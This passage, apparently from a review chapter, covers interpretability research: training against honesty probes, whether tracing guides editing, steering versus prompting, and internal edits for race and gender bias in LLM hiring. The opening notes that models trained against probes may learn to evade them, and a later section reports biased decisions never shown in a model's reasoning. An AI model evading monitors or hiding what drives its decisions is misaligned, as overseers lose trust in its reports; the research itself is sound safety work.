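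These checks are good evidence that the model learned to correct errors and not just to score well on the probes. But Gemini also supplied the labels for training the probes, so the model could have learned to exploit mistakes that Gemini makes consistently. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still teach the model to evade the probes.

Their detailed results also show a side effect. Before training, Gemma kept between 29 and 44 percent of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, but after training it kept almost none. This is probably because training rewarded successful retractions and corrections but not keeping a claim. The harm was limited because the probes wrongly flagged only about one true claim per answer.

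In about 3 percent of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text. Asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a detail, then said it had never heard of the case. It then kept describing the case and retracting what it had written.

Another way to prevent evasion is to keep retraining the probes as the model changes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, this made models safer and more honest, and new probes could still detect both properties. But the probes didn't specify what a good answer looks like, and the model often responded to harmful requests by reframing the task, writing placeholder text or giving an empty answer instead of refusing.

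The type of training also affects whether probes keep working. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared training on examples of good answers with training on pairs of better and worse ones. Probes could still detect toxicity after training on pairs, but not after training on good answers alone. Toxicity is easy to recognize in a model's text, so developers can catch it without probes. The study did not test deception, which may leave no sign in the text.

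## Whether finding a component helps to change it

Much of the work on model internals assumes that the best place to change a behaviour is the component responsible for it. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning when they used tracing to choose the layer where ROME replaces a fact. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the tracing, but a successful edit in one layer is weak evidence that it is the best layer to edit unless someone has also tried the others.

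The hiring network shows how the assumption can fail. Patching h1 has no effect on April's penalty, yet the developer can remove the penalty by raising the weight from employment gap into h1 from 0 to 3. This raises April's h1 to 11 and her score to 8, while Ben's score stays at 5. The neuron h2 carries the whole penalty, but setting the weight from h2 into the score to 0 wrongly lets Ben pass.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

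In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption on GPT-J, using 652 facts that the model knew. For each fact, they compared two measures at nine of the model's 28 layers:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Adding noise to the subject's name lowers the probability of the correct answer, and restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers recovers some of it. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that is recovered. If noise lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.02 and restoring raises it to 0.47, the tracing effect is 0.5. Edit success is the rise in the probability of a new, false answer after ROME edits the layer, divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75.

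Hase and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J generally did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, although the assumption implies they should. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent, so once the layer was known, tracing a particular fact added almost nothing to predicting whether an edit would succeed.

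ROME's average success was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The main result is therefore less informative about harder kinds of editing. But it also counts against the assumption that edits work best where tracing locates a fact, since they worked almost as well in layers where tracing had found little. ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

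The researchers then tried to find a closer link between tracing results and edit success. They tested four other tasks: erasing a fact, strengthening it, replacing it with the answer the model gave when noise was added to the name, and making the model answer correctly despite the noise. They used four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. Edit success now varied more, and the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of that variance on average. Adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to answer correctly despite the noise, which is nearly the same as tracing itself and has little practical use.

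Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing requires knowing where a change would alter the answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and they do not settle on an explanation.

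Tracing was still useful for choosing the token position for an edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The experiments also covered only short factual prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### Editing models that fill in blanks

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeated the comparison in models that write by filling in blanks. The researchers edited facts in four neighbouring layers at a time, moving through the whole model, and compared the success rates with the tracing effects. The rank correlation was 0.98 for the model LLaDA and 0.33 for the model Dream.

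The figure for Dream was low because edits kept working in later layers, well past the point where the tracing effects had faded. Poor localization doesn't explain it, since tracing agreed almost perfectly with two other localization methods, with correlations of 0.98. In a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, tracing pointed to the first token of the subject's name, but edits succeeded 62 percent of the time there and 91 percent of the time at the last token.

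The 0.98 for LLaDA is consistent with the GPT-J results because it comes from comparing averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing one fact helps to edit that fact. Tracing may find a region that is generally good for editing without showing where to edit a given fact. The researchers chose the layers for each model by trying edits and measuring their effects, which the Dream result suggests is the safer method.

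### Forecasting the effect from a small trial

Trying a small version of a change might predict what the full change will do, even if finding the component doesn't. Jing, Tian and colleagues tested this for steering in *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026). They made 3,000 records from nine sets of questions. One record was about how long a chemical sample takes to reach a certain state, with 72.0 seconds as the right answer and 56.6 as the wrong one. Each record had three prompts about the target fact, three about closely related knowledge and four about general knowledge, such as Newton's laws.

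For every record, the researchers found directions in two layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, and steered forward and backward along them at several strengths. They measured the change in the *answer margin*, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. They counted a change only if it passed a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the effects of steering along random directions. They called a result clean if, at some strength, the target moved past its threshold without comparable damage to related or general knowledge.

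Clean results were rare. The best method of finding directions produced one for 12.3 percent of records, and random directions produced one for 8.9 percent. The rate for random directions is this high because each direction has several chances to pass the threshold.

The researchers then tried to forecast what steering would do at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. They started with basic information, such as the model's original answer margins and the layer. They added localization measures, such as how well the activations separated right statements from wrong ones, and finally the response to a trial at a strength of 0.1. The table shows results for a subset of 500 records, as AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

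| Outcome | Basic information | With localization | With the small trial too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Clean result | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Damage to related knowledge | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Damage to general knowledge | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Localization hardly improved any forecast, while the trial improved all of them, especially forecasts of damage. The pattern was the same in two other small models. A trial also works in the hiring network, where lowering h2 by 0.1 raises April's score by 0.3, so lowering h2 by 1 should raise April's score by 3. The trial also raises Ben's score by 0.3, so the developer can see the side effect before making the full change.

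Jing and colleagues used the forecasts to choose a steering strength for each of 100 new records, or to leave the model unchanged. Compared with one fixed strength, this lowered the share of cases with damage to related knowledge from 6.0 to 1.8 percent when suppressing an answer and from 5.2 to 2.2 percent when strengthening one. It took about 2.6 tests per case instead of 26. But the method left the model unchanged in about 40 percent of cases, and its advantage over never steering was small for suppression and not statistically significant for strengthening.

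These results all concern answer margins. When the model wrote freely, steering did not reliably correct its wrong answers. The trials also predicted poorly how ROME would affect the same facts, so a developer who plans to edit weights needs to try an edit first.

### Training only the located layers

Developers can also use localization to decide which layers to retrain. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tried this on AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user might write "Ship the Sam draft now" when there is only one such draft, and the agent asks which one the user means. Four of the five models asked unnecessary questions on 84 to 90 percent of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36 percent.

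The researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the agent was about to ask a question, then used the probe's direction to steer the agent. Moving the activation strongly along this direction, at one layer and one token, turned 72 to 100 percent of the unnecessary questions into actions. The researchers tested random directions only with a milder procedure, and those turned none. With the same milder procedure, the learned direction changed 12 to 20 percent of cases in four models and 75 percent in Phi-4. The decision clearly depends on this direction, but comparing 72 to 100 percent with zero overstates the difference between the learned direction and random ones.

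They then fine-tuned each model on corrected examples with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. One version trained only the layers around the located one, and the other trained all layers on the same data. They set four requirements in advance:

- A simulated supervisor steps in at most half as often.
- The supervisor's total workload, including time spent watching, falls by at least half.
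- The agent asks at most 10 fewer useful questions per 100 unclear requests.
- Its score on a test of general abilities falls by at most 5 points.

The table shows how many complete runs met all four:

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

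On Qwen, training all layers made the agent ask 11 to 14 fewer useful questions per 100 and repeat questions the user had already answered. Training only the located layers avoided both problems. On Gemma, training only the located layers was the harmful option, because the agent stopped asking questions altogether, even when the request was unclear. The agent asked 12 to 15 fewer useful questions per 100 on OLMo and 51 to 92 fewer on Nemo.

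One reason may be that the layers that control a decision are too few to learn the conditions for it. In further tests, Gemma couldn't learn the corrections with 3 trainable layers. With 8 to 12 it learned never to ask, and it needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn when to ask. But Qwen managed with 8 of its 36 layers, and nobody knows why. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which models would suit restricted training. Both rules failed on new models, and the team decided not to fit a third.

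The experiment used short tasks with three items to choose from, and only five of 13 candidate models both asked unnecessary questions and sometimes acted directly. It is still a fair test of localization, because the researchers had good causal evidence for the location in all five models. Knowing the location gave a reliable advantage in only one of them.

### Comparing internal methods with prompts and fine-tuning

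Even a well-chosen internal change may be unnecessary if an instruction works as well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

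score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero rating scores 0. A method therefore gains nothing by producing nonsense that contains the concept.

The study also measured how well some of the methods detect a concept in text:

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
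| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may be nearly useless for producing it. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it trains a change to the activations, as their own method ReFT-r1 does. The more important difference seems to be between methods trained to produce the concept and methods that find where the model represents it. One exception was a steering vector that was trained to produce the concept but scored only 0.026 on steering.

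Later studies have narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoder features perform nearly as well as LoRA on AxBench when labelled examples are used to choose them. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering method to copy how a prompt's effect varies from token to token. Their method compared well with prompting on AxBench and on giving a model a persona, but prompting was still better for complex instructions. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering matched or beat prompting for the broadest descriptions of a behaviour but fell well behind for more specific ones.

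These comparisons can miss side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Every steering method that produced more of the target concept than prompting also caused more side effects overall. On the 2B model, for example, the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating by 1.31 points and lowered relevance by 0.48, while a prompt raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11.

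Side effects were often worse on requests in languages other than English. Steering along the difference between averages added the concept about as often in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but it reduced fluency by an average of 0.58 points in those languages, compared with 0.26 in English. A developer who tested only in English would have underestimated the loss in the other languages by more than half.

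Internal methods have some advantages. Steering can have stronger effects than a prompt, and it can depend on what the model is about to do. Zavattari and colleagues steered Qwen only when probes indicated that a request was clear and that the agent was about to ask a question anyway. Failures fell by 74 to 83 percent. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions slightly increased the number of times the supervisor stepped in, but they tried only that instruction, so a better prompt might have worked. Ostermann and colleagues point out that few studies compare steering with fine-tuning, which makes it hard to say how often these advantages matter.

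### Why an important component can be hard to control

Several components may have the same effect. Suppose the hiring network had two identical neurons that each took 1.5 points off April's score. Patching either one would raise her score to 6.5, so a developer would correctly conclude that the neuron matters, but editing only that neuron would leave half of the penalty. Masked diffusion models seem to have this problem with facts. Restoring activations in any one region recovered less of the right answer than in comparable ordinary models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with equal confidence.

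A component may also have other uses, as h2 does. In Gemma, the direction for asking unnecessary questions overlapped strongly with a direction for following a general instruction to always or never ask. Zavattari and colleagues searched the features of a sparse autoencoder for a way to control unnecessary questions separately, but did not find one. Changing the features specific to unnecessary questions altered none of 78 decisions. Changing the ten features that best predicted a question altered seven, but those features also shifted the general style the most.

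Later components can also undo a change. With the backup neuron h4 from the earlier example, even the careful edit to the weight from employment gap into h2 leaves April's score at 5. Raising the weight from employment gap into h1 to 3 still works, because h4 doesn't respond to h1. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering the language a model writes in, warns that later layers can amplify, rotate or weaken an edit. Zavattari and colleagues suspected that this was why restricted training failed on OLMo, where the located layers are near the middle of the network, but the rule they based on this idea was one of the two that failed.

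A model can contain information that has little influence on its decisions. In four of the five agent models, the activations correctly showed that the request was clear even when the agent asked a question. The researchers changed this information in two models, and the agents' decisions hardly changed. A developer who tried to make those models better at recognizing unclear requests would have been improving a part that already worked.

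### Testing a changed model

Since localization can't guarantee a good change, the developer has to test the changed model. Orgad and colleagues propose that researchers check whether a change outperforms standard alternatives, whether it acts on the components they claim, whether it generalizes and whether it leaves other behaviour alone. For the hiring system, these criteria lead to six tests:

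1. Measure the target effect on applicants who played no part in designing the change. Everyone with a gap should gain three points.
2. Reword the input. A language model that reads résumés should treat "career break" and "two years out of work" in the same way.
3. Try related cases. Ben's score should stay at 5, and an applicant with both a gap and a missing certificate should still lose three points for the certificate.
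4. Test unrelated abilities, such as ranking people without gaps by skill, and general knowledge if the system uses a language model.
5. Make random changes of the same size and compare their effects.
6. Compare the change with a prompt, ordinary fine-tuning and any simpler fix.

The random changes have to be strong enough for a fair comparison. Sakata and colleagues scaled each random direction to the same length as the learned one and averaged the results over five draws. The random directions had much less effect in all four models, so not just any change of that size would have worked.

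The developer should choose the strength of a change on one set of cases and test it on another, as Wu and colleagues did. Setting the pass marks in advance prevents the developer from relaxing them after a disappointing result. Repeating the whole procedure is also worthwhile. In three runs on Phi-4, restricted training reduced the supervisor's workload by 28, 49.5 and 72 percent, so a developer who stopped after one run could have reached different conclusions depending on which run it was.

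Simple fixes are worth trying at the start of this process as well as at the end. Zavattari and colleagues had first planned to study agents that repeated a question after the user had answered it, which happened in 45 to 67 percent of cases. They then found that the software around the model wasn't showing the agent its own earlier question. They corrected this in two models, and the problem disappeared in both without any change to the weights.

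The developer of the hiring network could also simply delete the employment gap from every application, which has the same effect as the careful edit and doesn't require knowing what h2 does. This might not be enough for a language model that reads whole résumés, because the model could still infer the gap from the dates.

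## Making a model fairer from the inside

A language model that reads whole résumés can infer an applicant's gender from a name or a pronoun, and may guess their race from the name. Karvonen and Marks tested whether developers can stop these cues from affecting who gets an interview. They used real résumés to compare written instructions with a change to the model's inner workings, and measured the drawbacks of the internal change.

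### Interview decisions in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks took about 110 real résumés from information technology workers and made four versions of each, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. A language model then decided whether to interview each applicant. Since the qualifications were identical, any consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the race and gender cues.

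Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning that favouring or disfavouring any group would cause legal trouble
- an instruction to look for hidden assumptions, such as requirements the job doesn't really need
- a long statement about equal opportunity

With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work. Averaged over all four, no model's racial gap in interview rates exceeded 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the average gap reached almost 12 points. When gaps appeared, they consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

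Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's page left gaps of similar size. Other effects of wording were hard to predict. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average racial gap of 8.4 points when it answered only yes or no, and 0.1 points when it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning. The gap rose to 7.4 points when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

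*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese corporate setting and found that they favoured women. Here too, telling the models to disregard gender did not reduce the bias, but removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of it.

### Shifting the race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks edited four open-weight models (Mistral Small 24B and three of Google's Gemma models). They could measure bias in the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but could not edit them, because those models' activations are private.

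The researchers took the directions for race and gender from a separate set of 116 short scenarios that a language model had written about decisions such as hiring and lending. Each direction is the difference between the average activations of two groups, with every entry divided by how much that activation normally varies. They then applied affine concept editing, the shift to a neutral midpoint, to every token at every layer. They used none of the résumés to find the directions, so the experiment also tested whether the directions generalize.

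This table shows the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean the gap favours Black applicants. The last column gives the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, before and after the edit.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after the edit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% → 79.8% |
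| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% |

Across all the tests, including gender gaps and prompts with General Motors' details, the average gap after editing was usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. Instructions alone left much larger gaps. Only Gemma-3 12B lost much general knowledge after editing.

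Some prompts produced larger gaps than the averages show. With the instruction about hidden assumptions, the edited Gemma-3 12B accepted women 5.4 percentage points more often than men, up from 3.6 before the edit. With the long statement about equal opportunity, it accepted men 3.2 points more often, so the two gaps partly cancel in the average. A gap of 5.4 points is only 12 applications out of 222, and chance may explain some of it, but an employer uses one prompt, so the average of four may not reflect the gap in its decisions.

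Deleting the names and pronouns would also have closed these gaps. The internal edit is more useful when other information reveals race. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their inputs exclude protected attributes.

Karvonen and Marks therefore ran a second test on anonymized résumés. To each they added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B both favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, by an average of 7.6 points. After the same edit, they favoured candidates from the predominantly White colleges by 1.0 and 2.1 points.

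A college can also suggest prestige or region, so the original gap may not be entirely about race. But the race direction came from a dataset unrelated to these colleges, and shifting activations along it removed most of the gap. This result is the study's best argument for an internal change, since an employer may want to keep education on the résumé.

### Reasoning that never mentions race

A recruiter may not catch bias by reading a model's explanations. In settings where the commercial models' decisions were clearly biased, Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a second language model, and found none.

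They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it accepted Black and female applicants at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name and pronouns, but this never appeared in its reasoning. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, reasoning that the applicant's skills from government work would transfer. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because the experience was mostly in government and the military.

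Leaving the final decision to a person may not help much. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés using recommendations from simulated AI systems, and those recommendations favored certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

A model's activations may give better warning of bias than its explanations do. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that grade answers. Irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked an answer, shifted the models' activations in particular directions. Pushing the activations in these directions reproduced the biased scores on unaltered answers, and pushing them the opposite way restored normal scores. Pushing them equally far in random directions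 had about a tenth of the effect.

A simple classifier that used these directions also predicted which answers would lose points unfairly. On three benchmarks not used in its training, its AUC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a method that used only the text. A similar classifier could flag job applications for review, but someone would have to test it on hiring decisions first.

### Removing part of an attention head's output

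Shifting activations at every layer affects the whole model. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tried a narrower repair called ROBIN on four small, older language models:

1. Take sentences with gendered pronouns and make a copy of each with the opposite pronouns.
2. Rank the attention heads by how sensitive the model's confidence in these pronouns is to each head's attention weights.
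3. For each of the top 20 heads, record how its output differs between the two versions, and find the four directions that account for most of the difference.
4. Remove the part of the head's output that lies along those directions whenever the model runs.

The table compares ROBIN with zeroing the top 20 heads, which Jahan chose with a slightly simpler ranking. Bias is the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, multiplied by 100. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both measures.

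| Model | Gap before | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity before | Perplexity, heads zeroed | Perplexity, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |

Both repairs reduced the gap, but ROBIN damaged the models' predictions much less. The rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the difference probably comes from how the heads were changed. Zeroing a head also removes whatever else it does, as with h2.

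The evidence for greater fairness is weaker. Jahan used the same set of sentences to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the result. The gap would also shrink if a model became less confident about both pronouns. On a separate test of stereotypes, some results improved and others got worse. Jahan does not claim that the repaired models would treat people more fairly in real use.

### Training or fixing selected neurons

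Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I Can Debias*, looked for neurons that help a model avoid stereotypes. They used questions that didn't give enough information to answer. In one example, Daniel and Susan both got challenging maths questions in an interview, and the model has to say who is good at maths. The right response is "Can't answer".

In this study, a neuron is one column of a weight matrix inside an attention block, unlike h2, which corresponds to a neuron in an MLP. For each social category, the researchers compared ten questions a model answered with a stereotype and ten it answered correctly. They selected neurons whose effects were similar within each set but differed between the two.

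These neurons held less than 2 percent of the parameters. Switching them off in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reduced average accuracy on the questions from 71 to 3 percent, while switching off random neurons left it at 64 percent. Scores on other tasks also fell by about a third, so the neurons do more than prevent stereotyped answers.

The team then trained only the selected neurons, which raised accuracy to between 97 and 98 percent and slightly improved general abilities. Half of the training questions contained enough information to be answered, because without such questions the models learned to refuse too often.

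Locating the neurons made little difference to this result. Training the neurons with the largest weights, chosen without regard to bias, also gave 97 to 98 percent, as did fine-tuning with LoRA. Training the selected neurons had a larger advantage on prompts designed to make the models drop their safeguards. It gave scores of 89 to 94 percent, higher than training the neurons with the largest weights on all three models and higher than LoRA on two. LoRA also made open-ended answers less fair on every model, while training the selected neurons mostly avoided this.

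In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) held certain activations constant without changing the model's weights. They first searched for words that make a model lean towards one group. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gender words included "gentle" and "nurturing". They then used integrated gradients to find which activations entering the model's last layer contributed most to the bias. Holding an activation constant stops it from carrying any information about the input.

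In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, the original model chose the stereotyped option 62.6 percent of the time and the opposite one 37.4 percent, a gap of 25.3 points. One version of the method reduced the gap to 1.0 point. The effect was smaller on another test, where the model's preference for gender stereotypes fell from 77 to about 70 percent (50 percent would be neutral).

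An even split in a model's answers does not always mean that the repair worked well. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that had lost all its abilities would answer at random and appear unbiased. An older neuron-based method almost closed the pronoun gap in a smaller Llama model, but 13 percent of the answers then matched neither option.

Questions like the one about Daniel and Susan help detect this problem, because some versions include enough information to answer. With the same method, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 54.5 to 74.5 percent when the information was insufficient, and fell only from 91.2 to 89.0 percent when it was sufficient. Prompting the model to reconsider its answers raised accuracy further, to 87.7 percent, when the information was insufficient, but lowered it to 73.0 percent when the information was sufficient.

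### Bias that moves when the model changes

An employer might fine-tune a repaired model on its own documents. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, give a reason to check the repair afterwards. They studied language models' tendency to describe "us" more positively than "them". They gave models prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" and measured how much more probable happy words were than unhappy ones as the next word.

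Attribution patching was used to rank the connections between components in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B. In most cases, the top 5 percent of connections accounted for at least 90 percent of the estimated effect. But keeping only the top 30 connections was far from enough to reproduce the behaviour, as the measured sentiment differed from the full model's by 61 to 86 percent.

The important connections also changed with further training. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts, and compared the top 300 connections before and after. For positive descriptions of "us", GPT-2 Small kept 92 percent of them and Llama 2 7B kept 2 percent. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to reduce the bias replaced all 300, although 84 percent of the top connections for the two groups combined remained.

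Karvonen and Marks did not test whether their edit still works after fine-tuning. Directions may be more stable than rankings of connections. Even so, a developer who fine-tunes an edited model should measure the gaps again and may have to find new directions.

Prama and colleagues also conclude that the bias is entangled with general language ability. Patching the top 1 percent of connections in Llama 3 8B reduced the bias score by 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for random connections. It also lowered the score on a test of everyday reasoning by 54 percent, but patching random connections lowered that score by 50 percent, so the drop is weak evidence that the bias connections in particular support language ability. Replacing that many connections at once, more than 5,000 in this model, seems to break the model whichever ones they are.

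### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

A gap between two groups can close in several ways. This table shows how often the models in the Meta test accepted applicants, averaged over the four instructions:

| Model | White applicants, before → after | Black applicants, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% → 33.2% | 45.5% → 32.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% → 66.9% | 58.6% → 67.1% |

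In Mistral, the edit closed the gap almost entirely by rejecting more Black applicants, while White applicants gained nothing. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. In Gemma-3 12B, the model became much more lenient overall, and both groups did better. A developer who measured only the gap would miss this difference.

The study has no record of which applicants could do the job, so it can't show whether Mistral's old or new acceptance rates were closer to correct. One could defend the result on the grounds that Black applicants had been getting an advantage over White applicants with identical résumés, and that an employer with a fixed number of interviews can't give more to one group without giving fewer to another.

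The hiring network can level down too. The developer could remove the penalty for employment gaps and take three points from everyone's score. April would still get 5 and fail. An applicant with the same skill, keywords and certificate but no employment gap would drop from 8 to 5 and also fail. Ben would drop from 5 to 2. Employment gaps would no longer affect anyone's score, but nobody would be better off. Developers should therefore report each group's selection rate before and after a change, as well as the difference between the groups.

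### When fairness criteria conflict

Karvonen and Marks tested whether a model makes the same decision about the same résumé under different names. A model could pass this test and still select fewer women, for example by penalizing a proxy for gender such as employment gaps. The developer has to decide which kind of fairness to aim for, and some kinds are incompatible.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women could do the job. In both groups, a model invites 80 percent of the capable applicants and 20 percent of the others:

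| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants invited | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Other applicants invited | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of invited applicants who are capable | 80% | 63% |

The model has the same error rates for both groups. But its selection rate for women is 12 points lower than for men, or 76 percent of the men's rate, which fails the four-fifths rule. An invitation is also weaker evidence of ability for a woman than for a man.

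To equalize the selection rates without inviting fewer men, the employer would have to invite 12 more women. Only six capable women remain, so at least six of the 12 could not do the job. Even in the best case, the model would reject 20 percent of capable men and no capable women, and only 60 percent of the invited women would be capable.

The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let b be the share of a group that is capable, t the share of capable applicants who get an invitation, and f the share of the others who do. Then:

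share of invited applicants who are capable = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

If a model invites the same share of suitable people (t) and the same share of unsuitable people (f) in both groups, its invitations will be correct more often in the group with a higher proportion of suitable people (b), unless f is zero. So when b differs between the groups, a model that sometimes invites unsuitable people can't have both equal error rates and invitations that are equally likely to be correct in each group. Changing the model's weights or activations can alter t and f, but it can't remove this conflict.

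The most important criterion depends partly on how much the developer trusts the records. If managers gave women lower ratings for the same work, more than 30 of the women may be capable. Equalizing error rates against those ratings would then preserve the managers' bias. Equal selection rates do not depend on the ratings, but they ignore real differences in qualifications.

The law also limits the choice. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race or sex, which rules out one direct way of equalizing selection rates. It is less clear how this ban would apply to shifting a model's activations.

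### When a protected attribute is relevant

In medicine, ignoring a protected attribute can make decisions worse. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Women have less muscle than men on average, so the same creatinine level usually indicates poorer kidney function in a woman. A hospital that erased sex from its model's activations could miss kidney disease in women.

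A widely used 2009 formula for estimating kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex. This made their kidneys look healthier and could delay treatment. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that leaves out race but keeps age and sex.

The developer therefore has to decide for each attribute and task whether to steer, using medical evidence that is not in the model's internals. For example, a hospital could steer its language model along the gender direction when the model reads job applications, but not when the same model is used for patient care.

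### Using sensitive data to find and correct bias

Karvonen and Marks found their directions without knowing any real person's race. But an employer that wants to measure the gap in selection rates among its own applicants needs to know each applicant's group. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and such audits depend on this information.

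The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion. Gender is personal data but not a special category. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such special category data to detect and correct bias. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, this exception is in Article 10(5).

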